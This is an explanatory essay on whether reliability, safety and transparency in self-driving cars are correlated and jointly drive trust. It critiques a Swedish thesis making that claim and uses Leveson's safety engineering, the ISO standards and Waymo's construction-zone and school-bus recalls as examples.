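# Reliability, safety and transparency as sources of trust in self-driving cars

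## What do trust, reliability, safety and transparency mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, has an automated system that does all the driving, at least within stated conditions, without a human watching the road. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers and have no driver. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo, an Alphabet company, had opened its robotaxi service in 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

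Some writers hold that reliability, safety and transparency are correlated in self-driving cars, and that together they contribute most to the trust that users, stakeholders and society place in the cars. Researchers use each of these words in more than one sense, so whether the claim is true could depend on which senses it uses.

### How the car drives, and why its decisions are hard to inspect

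Many self-driving systems work in three stages that repeat many times a second. In sensing, software combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a parked van and a cyclist, each with a position and a speed. In prediction, it estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist, for example, will probably ride straight on but may swerve out around the van. In planning, it picks a path and a speed that move the car toward its destination and leave room for the likely movements, so the car keeps its distance behind the cyclist.

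Learned models, chiefly neural networks, do much of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure changes until the function's outputs fit recorded examples. A car may hang back behind cyclists near parked vans even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. The behaviour results from all the values together, and an engineer learns very little by reading them one at a time. Where the stages are separate, the engineer can at least check what one stage passes to the next, and find out after a crash whether the software had detected the cyclist. Some newer systems train a single network to do most of the processing from camera images to steering, which leaves fewer such checkpoints. A system of this kind is usually called a black box, and Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous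 Vehicles*, write that distrust of AI is particularly evident where people cannot access the decision process.

### Driver assistance and driverless driving

Engineers and lawmakers usually classify driving automation by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
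|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not watch, but must respond to a takeover request (a signal to resume driving) |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
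| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for trust. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the human is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE International's chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 4, that person may sleep during the drive.

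Driver assistance and automated driving can look alike from inside the car. In December 2026 Mercedes-Benz was due to begin an early-access programme in selected California cities for a system that Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes as point-to-point driver assistance. It is built to help over a whole trip, but the person at the wheel remains responsible throughout. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4. They also go from one address to another, but nobody in them is responsible for the driving. Many experiments on trust concern Levels 2 and 3, where the participant has to decide when to take the wheel. A robotaxi passenger does not make that decision, so applying a result from one case to the other requires further argument.

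SAE International's levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system. Under its definitions, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The levels do not grade safety, and SAE states that they imply no judgement of how well a system performs. It gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem.

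SAE International avoids the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people apply them to everything from partial assistance to cars with no driver. A survey that asks about trust in self-driving cars without defining the term may therefore collect opinions about several kinds of car.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people come to rely on machines, gives a widely used definition of trust. In this definition, trust is the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve someone's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A passenger would not need to trust a self-driving car if they knew for certain what it would do, or if its mistakes could not hurt them.

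Lee and See deliberately call trust an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, which shapes an intention to rely on it, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Someone stranded at two in the morning may take a robotaxi without trusting it, and someone else may trust it completely but find the fare too high. Waymo's million and a half rides in a month are therefore evidence of reliance, but only indirect evidence of trust. A questionnaire item such as "I would ride in this car" measures intention, which is neither trust nor reliance.

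Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the car and its maker that make them deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. Standards bodies treat it as a set of characteristics. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international vocabulary, defines the term and gives a selected set of characteristics. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists reliability and safety among the characteristics of trustworthiness.

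People's trust in a car's automation can differ from how trustworthy it is. Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance has held its lane on its owner's commute for months, and she has begun to answer messages while it steers. She trusts it too much, because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, and a stalled lorry around a bend may be one of them. Her neighbour could travel to work in a robotaxi that crashes less often per mile than he does, but he trusts it too little and drives himself because the empty driver's seat frightens him.

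Lee and See call her error overtrust and his distrust. Her overtrust leads to misuse, which means relying on a machine beyond what it can do, and his distrust leads to disuse, which means rejecting a capable one. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies overtrust and distrust to driving. A distrustful driver keeps control even where the automation would drive more safely, and an overtrusting driver puts other road users at risk as well as the people in the car.

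Calibrated trust lies between the two errors and matches what the system can do. It involves more than an overall level of confidence. Lee and See describe resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether that trust attaches to a particular function or mode. A Level 4 car may handle a dry city street well and be unfit for snow, so a passenger who trusts it equally in both will be wrong about at least one. An increase in trust can therefore be good or bad, depending on how capable the car was and how much people trusted it to begin with. This is easy to forget because much of the research treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption. Kaufman and colleagues share that concern but note that higher trust is not always good.

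### Reliability and safety

NIST adopts the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, which is the ability of an item to do what is required of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim that a car is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a function, a period or distance, and the conditions. For example, a robotaxi might detect red lights almost without fail and still strand its passengers once a week. Both facts describe its reliability, so simply calling the car reliable leaves unclear which is meant.

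Safety is freedom from unreasonable risk of harm to anyone in or near the vehicle. A stricter definition, cited by NIST and also from ISO/IEC, says that under defined conditions a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. If taken literally, no car that moves among pedestrians could meet it. The first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, set a test that a real vehicle could pass. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and that it must drive at least as well as a competent human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes an earlier draft that used the phrase "competent and careful human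 driver", a higher bar than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or on the phone.

Whether a risk is "unreasonable" is a judgement about which risks a society will accept. Crash rates can inform that judgement, but no instrument can measure it. Reliability is closer to a plain engineering quantity. Engineering standards distinguish it from safety because a part can meet its specification every time even when the specification is wrong.

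### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency is the least precise of these terms. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), a review of research on cars that explain their behaviour, describes it as the degree to which people can observe and predict the system's operations. This description leaves open which people, but the review separates explanations for ordinary users from explanations for technical experts. These correspond to two of the three kinds of transparency worth distinguishing.

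User transparency is information that the car gives its occupants about what it detects, what it will do and why. For example, the car might show a cyclist as a moving figure on a screen, or play a spoken message that it is slowing for roadworks. The purpose of this information changes with the level of automation. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues observe that where a human may have to take over, it affects safety because the driver needs it to resume control. At Level 5, it may only help occupants feel comfortable and confident.

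Developer transparency means that engineers can inspect and trace how the system reached a decision. Learned models make this difficult. Some researchers build models that are interpretable by design, while others apply methods after the fact to explain an existing black box. Unlike a passenger display, this kind of transparency lets an expert trace an error to its source and correct the model.

Public disclosure is what a company tells regulators and the public about crashes, failures, remote help and testing. The new UN rules require a form of this. Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for oversight. California's ride statistics are another form. Hubbard uses them to point out that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, which riders could not learn from the screen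 in the car.

A company can be strong on one kind of transparency and weak on the others. It can show passengers a smooth animation of the surrounding traffic even if its engineers cannot trace how the planning network makes decisions. A company that publishes every crash may show its passengers only a map. An experiment in which on-screen explanations raised trust is evidence about user transparency, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether crash reporting would have the same effect.

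### What a car is and what people believe about it

Reliability and safety are properties of a car on the road, and investigators can estimate them from failures, crashes and distance driven. Perceived reliability and perceived safety are what people say they believe about those properties, usually by choosing a number on a scale. Trust questionnaires mostly yield correlations between these ratings, which don't establish that the properties themselves are correlated, since people who like a car may rate it highly on everything.

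The literature moves easily between trust and trustworthiness. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues list technical competence among the elements "central to establishing trustworthiness objectively", then define it as the user's belief that the car meets expectations of performance and reliability. That belief may be well founded, but it is still a fact about the user. A car with a hidden braking defect would score just as well as a sound one until the defect showed.

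Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) handle the distinction more carefully in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*. They showed 202 people eight examples of driving behaviour, cabin design and screen design, and asked how well each represented its intended style. Higher ratings were associated with a stronger sense of being able to manage the car and a stronger intention to use one, but not directly with trust. They note that a vehicle can fit its intended style well and still be unsafe, for example if that style is aggressive. The sample was small and nobody rode in a vehicle, so the result is weak evidence about real passengers. It does show that intention to use a car can be associated with something other than trust in it, which is consistent with Lee and See's sequence.

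### Who does the trusting

"Users, stakeholders and society" covers groups with very different evidence about whether a car deserves trust. Occupants have the feel of the ride, whatever the car displays, and their own past trips. This evidence is vivid but limited, because serious crashes are so rare that a person could take hundreds of uneventful rides in a car noticeably more dangerous than a good human driver.

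Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers did not choose the self-driving car and cannot see its screen, so they judge whether to trust it by how it moves and where they meet it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report studies in which pedestrians trusted automated cars more at crossings with traffic signals, where they expect the car to obey the light. They also report that a car's speed and distance influenced cyclists' trust the most. In another study they cite, motorcyclists trusted automated vehicles more than human drivers, whom they knew for speeding and not checking blind spots.

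Regulators and insurers can ask for evidence that people on the street never see. Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system and support its safety case with simulation, track tests and road trials. An insurer can compare claims across fleets. Their decisions to license or insure, which may not count as trust, rest more on documents and statistics than on how a ride felt.

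The wider public has the least direct contact with self-driving cars. Many people form a view of the cars before they have encountered one, based on news reports, company announcements and experience with other technology. The same review cites research in which coverage of accidents made people distrust the cars. News of a single crash can reach millions of people who will never look up how many miles the cars have driven.

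## Where does the claim that the three belong together come from?

The claim appears almost word for word in a Swedish bachelor's thesis. In *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI*, Larsson and Jönelid (2023) arrange transparency, safety and reliability in a triangle and call them the pillars of trustworthy AI. They wrote the thesis at Luleå University of Technology to find out whether designers and engineers think differently about the ethics of autonomous cars. They assembled the triangle from earlier literature, not from their own findings, and based their interview questions on it, so the interviews were unlikely to reveal that something else mattered more.

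Their short argument for the triangle is that transparency helps people understand a system, which makes it trustworthy, and that reliable technology can make a system safer. They conclude that all three are correlated, on the grounds that all three "contribute to creating a trustworthy AI system". They do not explain why a more transparent car should also be safer or more reliable. They grant that responsibility, accountability and privacy matter too, but call their three the biggest contributors to trust. They cite ten works for this claim but do not describe how they weighed one factor against another.

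Some of the correlation between the three comes from how they are defined. Reliability covers accuracy, downtime and bugs, but also an emphasis on accountability, fairness and comprehensibility, and being comprehensible is partly the same as being transparent. Safety includes the requirement that a system behave as intended, which is close to what engineers mean by reliability. Cars' scores on these definitions would probably be correlated even if the cars that broke down least injured just as many people as the rest.

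### What the six interviewees thought

Larsson and Jönelid interviewed three designers and three engineers online, for 28 minutes each on average. Most were academics. One designer studied digital transformation in rural areas, and one engineer had worked on trucks, cars and race cars. Larsson and Jönelid asked what each person did for a living, then used their own judgement to classify them as a designer or an engineer.

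The interviews were about Level 4 cars, described in the paper as needing human help in some situations, such as bad weather or dirt roads. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 4 car must be able to come to a safe stop without that help. The interviewees may therefore have been thinking of something closer to Level 3, where the person in the car has more use for information.

Transparency divided the groups most. Engineer A wanted the vehicle to have a certificate and thought that "the end user does not need to know how it works". Engineer B, imagining the ride as a passenger, just wanted the car to go forward and found the symbols and pings in existing cars a nuisance. The designers considered transparency for the user one of the most important ways to build trust. But Designer A complained that carmakers collect data from a car without informing the person who pays for it every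 month, which is a concern about privacy and company disclosure that an on-screen explanation of a lane change would not address.

The paper also concludes that teams usually develop user transparency and developer transparency separately, and that developer transparency is further along. It recommends designing the two together. If it is right about current practice, the two kinds of transparency don't rise and fall together, which makes it harder to say what reliability and safety are supposed to correlate with.

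The engineers were ready to trust a car's reliability once it had passed the relevant tests. The designers wanted to see other people use it first, although some would rely on it sooner if a company they knew, such as Volvo, had made it. Designer C wanted a track record of about a year, preferably in the setting where the car would drive. The paper paraphrases this as the cars being more reliable after a year on the road, but the designer would know more about the car by then even if it had become no more reliable.

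Interviewees in both groups considered safety highly important, and they disagreed about it least. The paper also cites Tesla's own crash figures as support, though these concern Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The interviewees' agreement is weak evidence about trust, because hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that safety is unimportant. Some interviewees saw the three pillars as interdependent and others saw them as separate, but the paper does not report how many took each view.

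A second triangle in the thesis gives each group an importance score from 0 to 1 for each pillar. Scores of 0.8 or more count as high, those from 0.4 to 0.79 as medium, and anything lower as low. Designers score higher on transparency, engineers score higher on reliability, and both score high on safety. Larsson and Jönelid do not explain how they derived the scores from half-hour interviews. Their printed interview guide includes no rating questions and no section on reliability, although two of its questions about trust mention a car's track record. They also describe the scores variously as importance, knowledge and potential to achieve trust. The scores are best taken as a rough summary of their impressions.

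The paper describes the study as exploratory, meant to generate hypotheses. It acknowledges that the small sample may affect the study's reliability and that more participants from more companies are needed. It still argues that the interviews support generalisations, because people with similar backgrounds had begun to give similar answers, but three people per group is a thin basis for that claim. The paper also notes that nobody has tried its recommendations in a workplace, and it suggests research into other influences on trust, such as security, integrity and responsibility.

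A later paper in the journal *NeuroQuantology*, Vaghani (2024), matches the thesis too closely for the two to count as independent findings. Vaghani reports that engineers place confidence in a system after rigorous testing and a successful track record, while designers put transparency and widespread adoption first. Both groups prioritise safety, but safety alone does not produce full confidence. The thesis has the same findings in nearly the same order, including the remark that wide adoption may not indicate reliability. Vaghani's abstract mentions case studies and stakeholder interviews but does not give the number of interviewees.

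### The sources behind the triangle

To support their ranking, Larsson and Jönelid cite an eleventh study, which they wrongly describe as placing transparency and reliability among the most significant ethical considerations in developing autonomous vehicles. Rothenberger, Fabian and Arunov (2019), in *Relevance of Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, asked about AI in general and mentioned self-driving cars only as background, in an example of a moral dilemma. They drew six guidelines from documents by companies, governments and other bodies. Seven experts and 51 online respondents, invited through Facebook and LinkedIn, then rated each guideline's importance on a five-point scale.

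| Guideline | What it meant in the study | Experts | Online survey | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The operator and user bear the blame for what the AI does | 4.71 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Data privacy | People must explicitly agree to the use of their private data | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.40 |
| Transparency | The system discloses that it is an AI | 4.43 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| Robustness | The algorithms resist manipulation | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.25 |
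| Minimal bias | The system keeps unfair bias as low as possible | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Purpose | The AI supports humans and does not replace them | 3.29 | 3.86 | 3.58 |

Neither reliability nor safety was on the list. "Transparency" meant only that people should know they are dealing with an AI, which a robotaxi passenger can tell from the empty driver's seat. Robustness is the closest to reliability, but the study's example is a voice assistant that should not order goods because of some outside influence. A car could resist such influence and still break down. Larsson and Jönelid acknowledge that the study left out safety, but argue that safety deserves the same priority because it is closely linked to reliability, which the study also left out.

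Responsibility and privacy, which the thesis mentions and then sets aside, took the top two places. The order depends on how the responses are weighted. Rothenberger and colleagues gave the average of the seven experts the same weight as the average of the 51 survey respondents. If every person counted equally, privacy would come first and transparency fourth, although the gaps are small either way. They acknowledge that both samples need to be larger. Some of their experts also argued that ethical guidelines should differ between applications, which is a reason not to apply a general ranking to cars.

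*Applied artificial intelligence and trust* (Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli, 2016) is the one work of the ten that does deal with autonomous vehicles, but its main finding lies outside the triangle. Hengstler, Enkel and Duelli used nine case studies from transport and medical technology to examine how firms foster trust in products that use AI. They found that people's trust combines trust in the technology with trust in the firm that makes it and in how that firm communicates, and that the two support each other. The designers who would rely sooner on a car from Volvo fit this account better than they fit the triangle.

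Larsson and Jönelid also take from Hengstler and colleagues the idea that safety is crucial for trust but not enough on its own, and they treat this as a reason to implement all three pillars with care. But this idea doesn't establish what else people need, which could be transparency or the maker's reputation. Case studies of firms can show how companies try to win trust, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much each effort adds.

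The claim that reliability, safety and transparency belong together draws most on *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, set the goal of "reliable, safe and trustworthy" systems. He wrote two of the ten works cited and initiated a third, HCI International's *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (2023), which has 26 co-authors. The ten citations therefore represent fewer than ten independent judgements.

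Shneiderman links each of the three words to a different kind of practice. Engineers make a system reliable through technical work such as audit trails, benchmark tests and continuous checks on data quality. Managers make it safe by building an open culture in which staff report problems and the company publishes its failures. Independent bodies, including regulators, auditors and insurers, make it trustworthy by reviewing how the company designs, operates and maintains it. He chooses "trustworthy" as the stronger word because people may trust a system that does not deserve it.

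Transparency is not one of Shneiderman's three qualities. He lists explainability among the things that good technical practice supports, which places it under reliability, while public reports of failures fall under safety. Larsson and Jönelid made transparency a separate factor alongside reliability and safety, and treated trustworthiness as the result of all three. Their model leaves out the independent oversight that Shneiderman thought produced trustworthiness. But one of their interviewees, Engineer A, mentioned a form of oversight, expecting people to trust the cars more once traffic regulations covered them.

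Other writers have not settled where explanation belongs either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a survey of open problems in explaining AI systems, reports that some authors treat trustworthiness as the goal of explainability, while others treat explainability as a part of trustworthiness. If it is a part, then more explainable systems are by definition more trustworthy, other things being equal, and no experiment could show otherwise. Whether passengers trust them more would still be an open question.

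Shneiderman's larger argument is that automation and human control are two separate scales, so a design can be high on both. Designers often assume that more automation must leave people with less control, and he criticises SAE International's levels for building that assumption into thinking about cars. His example is a lift, which runs automatically but lets passengers choose the floor and watch their progress, and lets firefighters override it. He rated the self-driving cars of 2020 as high in automation but inadequate in human control, and hoped for cars that were high on both by 2040. The scheme is still in use, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates it.

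He also reported growing doubt that cars in which passengers could read or sleep would be possible within a decade. That doubt has since proved wrong in the cities where Waymo runs its driverless service. He supports his argument with design examples but offers no data on whether people place more trust in systems that fit the scheme. He also does not claim that reliability, safety and trustworthiness are correlated.

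### Why a shared effect on trust is not enough

Correlation measures how closely two things vary together across a set of cases. It ranges from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Larsson and Jönelid infer from each property's contribution to trust that the three correlate with one another. This does not follow, as an imaginary population of cars shows.

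Suppose that half of all cars are reliable, half are safe and half are transparent, and that the three properties are independent. Then there are eight equally common types of car. Suppose also that people trust a car if it has at least two of the properties.

| Reliable | Safe | Transparent | Do people trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
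| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

People trust three of the four reliable types but only one of the four unreliable types. When two yes/no properties each hold in half of all cases, their correlation is the difference between these shares, so reliability correlates with trust at 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Safety and transparency also each correlate with trust at 0.5. But half of the reliable types are safe, and so are half of the unreliable ones, so the correlation between reliability and safety is 0.

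The result changes if a researcher looks only at the cars people trust, the top four rows. Two of the three reliable types there are safe, and so is the one unreliable type, because a car that lacks one property needs both of the others to be trusted. Safety and reliability are equally common among these cars, so the correlation is again the difference between the shares of safe types, 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Someone who studied only trusted cars could therefore conclude that manufacturers were trading safety against reliability, even though none of them had done so.

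Two properties that both correlate positively with trust are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if the squares of their correlations with trust add up to more than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71. In the imaginary population, the squares add up to only 0.5.

Real cars may differ from imaginary ones, and Shneiderman's list of practices suggests a better argument for a correlation than the one in the thesis. Suppose a company keeps a detailed log of everything its cars detect and decide. Its engineers can trace a bad decision to its source, correct the fault before it causes another breakdown or crash, and give regulators a full account. The same practice would then improve developer transparency, reliability, safety and public disclosure. If some companies did this much better than others, the properties would correlate across companies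 because they had a common cause, whether or not anyone trusted the cars. But this argument gives little reason to expect user transparency, which the thesis puts first, to correlate with the other properties.

### Four claims that evidence could test

The original statement could mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

*The three rise and fall together.* To test this, a researcher would measure failures, harm and some specified kind of transparency across many cars, software versions or companies. A single car that seldom fails but often hits cyclists would refute the stronger claim that reliability guarantees safety, but not this one, because a correlation allows exceptions. Researchers can also survey whether people who rate a car as reliable rate it as safe, but that tests a claim about people's beliefs.

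*Each of the three raises trust.* The best test of this claim is an experiment that changes one property and holds the others fixed. For instance, two groups could ride the same route in the same car, with only one group seeing explanations on the screen. A survey correlation is weaker evidence because people who already trust a car may rate it as safer for that reason. Even a clear experimental result would not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

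*The effect of one depends on the others.* This is probably what some of the Luleå interviewees meant by "interdependent". In the imaginary population, making a car transparent wins people's trust only if the car has exactly one of the other two properties. If it has neither, people still don't trust it, and if it has both, they already do. If each property instead added one point of trust, its effect would not depend on the others. An experiment can tell these cases apart by testing every combination of two properties, such as a smooth or faulty ride with or without explanations.

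To show that reliability, safety and transparency together outweigh all other influences on trust, a study has to measure those others too, including privacy, responsibility and the maker's reputation. The result also depends on how much the cars in the study differ. If they are all about equally safe, safety cannot explain why people trust some of them more than others, even though a dangerous car might lose their trust at once.

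In the imaginary population, each property raises trust, its effect depends on the other two, and the three together completely determine trust, yet they are not correlated. Properties can also be correlated without determining trust. If a few careful companies built all the reliable, safe and transparent cars, the three properties would be strongly correlated, even if passengers based their trust only on the brand.

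## Is a reliable self-driving car a safe one?

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that it is false to assume that greater reliability makes a system safer. She calls this assumption one of the most pervasive in engineering. Of the links in the original statement, the one between reliability and safety seems to need the least proof, because failing brakes hurt people and a car that fails less often should hurt fewer.

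She defines failure as a part not doing what its specification requires, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A part that never fails can therefore still help cause an accident if its specification is wrong.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though its legs and software both worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief spurious signals, which was normal for legs of that type. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their software shut down the engines while the craft was still falling. More reliable legs would not have saved the mission, because the designers had overlooked how the legs and software would interact.

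Leveson also describes the reverse, a system that fails often but harmlessly because its designers made sure that it fails into a safe state. She argues that reliability and safety remain distinct even when one looks at the whole system. A chemical plant, for example, can deliver its product on schedule for years while it leaks toxins into the surrounding area. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The two can even conflict, most obviously when a system must either retreat to a safe state or keep working at a higher risk of an accident. A robotaxi faces this choice whenever its software is unsure what lies ahead.

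### Where reliability is necessary

For some functions, safety does require reliability. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour without brakes has no harmless state to fall back on, so braking has to work almost every time.

Leveson's view still holds for the individual parts. Suppose a car has two separate brake circuits, each of which fails once in 10,000 stops. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail on the same stop only once in 100 million stops, so braking as a whole is reliable even though neither circuit is especially reliable. But if both circuits draw power from the same battery, a flat battery disables both, and most of the benefit of having two disappears.

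Failing safely also requires reliability. A Level 4 car may abandon many trips and still be safe, but only if the manoeuvre it uses to stop safely almost always works. So safety requires high reliability in some functions, such as braking, steering and coming to a safe stop, and much less in others, such as finishing the trip.

If a car's specification said "never injure anyone", every injury would count as a failure, and a perfectly reliable car would be safe by definition. But engineers would still have to work out which behaviours injure people, and they could miss some. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a behaviour that nobody had thought to rule out.

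### How the engineering standards divide the problem

The car industry has separate standards for hazards that come from faults and hazards that do not. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. In a robotaxi, engineers cannot count on a driver to help avoid the harm. For the most serious hazards, the usual hardware target is fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. A fault that keeps the car from starting makes it unreliable but poses little danger, so it gets a low rating or none.

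ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from the limits of the intended function or from foreseeable misuse. A working camera may be unable to make out a pedestrian against a low sun, or the designers may never have considered a horse and cart. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations. Testing can reveal more of the unknown ones, but it cannot show that none are left.

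ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. A neural network's behaviour depends on its training examples, so safety work under the specification includes checking whether those examples are correctly labelled and cover the conditions the car will meet. It also includes checking how well the network handles cases it has not seen before.

### A perception error with nothing broken

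A self-driving car can make a dangerous mistake without having a fault. Suppose a road crew closes a motorway ramp at night and parks a trailer beside it with a "ramp closed" sign turned slightly away from the traffic. As a self-driving car approaches, its cameras record the sign clearly and its lidar correctly measures the distance to the trailer. But the network that classifies objects was trained mostly on signs that were mounted on posts and faced the road. It gives "closure sign" a score of 0.3 and "parked trailer" a score of 0.6, and the software keeps the label with the higher score. Because the planning software receives only the label "parked trailer" and the map shows the ramp as open, the car drives up the ramp at normal speed toward the workers.

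Every sensor and processor in this car worked, and the code ran as written. If engineers replayed the recording, they would get the same mistake every time. A backup computer would protect against a broken processor, but it would make the same error if it ran the same network. Better training examples or a live feed of planned road closures might help.

Whether the car was unreliable depends on how its makers wrote the requirement. The network failed if it had to recognise every closure sign, but it may have passed if it had to recognise 99% of the signs in a test set. Requirements for learned components are often statistical, so a network can meet its specification and still miss a sign that matters for safety.

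Real robotaxis have made similar mistakes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The filing does not rule out a fault, but the remedy was new software and operating procedures, with no new sensors or other hardware, which suggests the kind of problem that ISO 21448 addresses.

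Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Waymo recorded eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Within days of the announcement, Waymo filed two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was for the closed lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

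None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, but the state still judged the risk unacceptable. That judgment fits a definition of safety based on risk better than one based on past accidents.

### The school buses

Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus in this situation, then drove on while its stop arm was still out.

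NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the sensors were fully functional throughout. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the danger came from an interaction between two parts of the design, although here the software also got the situation wrong.

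Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles to stop them from illegally passing school buses. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing new software on 17 November. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced updates to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

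NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

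This example fits Leveson's point less neatly because the remote worker made an error. But the car could have followed its design at every step and still passed the bus. Measuring only the vehicle's reliability would not have revealed the problem.

### Two invented fleets

Imagine two fleets that drive the same streets in the same weather. All the numbers are invented, and the injuries are those the cars cause in collisions while driving.

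| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Times a car stops and cannot continue | 200 | 10 |
| Average distance between such stops | 5,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| People injured | 1 | 5 |

Fleet B is 20 times as reliable at finishing its trips, but it injures five times as many people. Its cars might keep driving in uncertain situations where Fleet A's cars stop.

A regular passenger would have trouble noticing which fleet is safer, because most passengers of either fleet would never see an injury. Someone who takes 500 five-mile rides travels 2,500 miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 39% in Fleet A and 2.5% in Fleet B. The chance that the cars injure anyone during those rides is about 0.25% in Fleet A and 1.2% in Fleet B.

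The example shows that a more reliable fleet is not necessarily safer. Reliability and safety could still be correlated across many fleets, but the real incidents described here are not enough to tell, because nearly all of them involve Waymo.

### When stopping is the hazard

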